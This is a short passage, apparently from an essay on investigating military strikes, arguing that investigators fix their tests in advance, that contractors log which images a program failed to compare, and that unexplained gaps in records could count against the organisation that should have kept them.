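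An outside investigator should decide which tests to run, and what counts as corrected data, before anyone sees the results, so that it is harder to pick a convenient test. The choice of what to log also matters, because a contractor could record every click by a reviewer but not which images the program failed to compare. The Vincennes inquiry had a similar gap because the display recordings were missing.

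Parties that expect to be blamed may prefer to keep no records. When someone destroys evidence, some courts let the judge or jury assume that it would have hurt that person's case. Strike investigators could likewise hold an unexplained gap in the records against the organisation that should have kept them. That would sometimes be unfair, since war destroys records too, and it would not establish what caused the deaths. But it would give armies and contractors a reason to keep the evidence.
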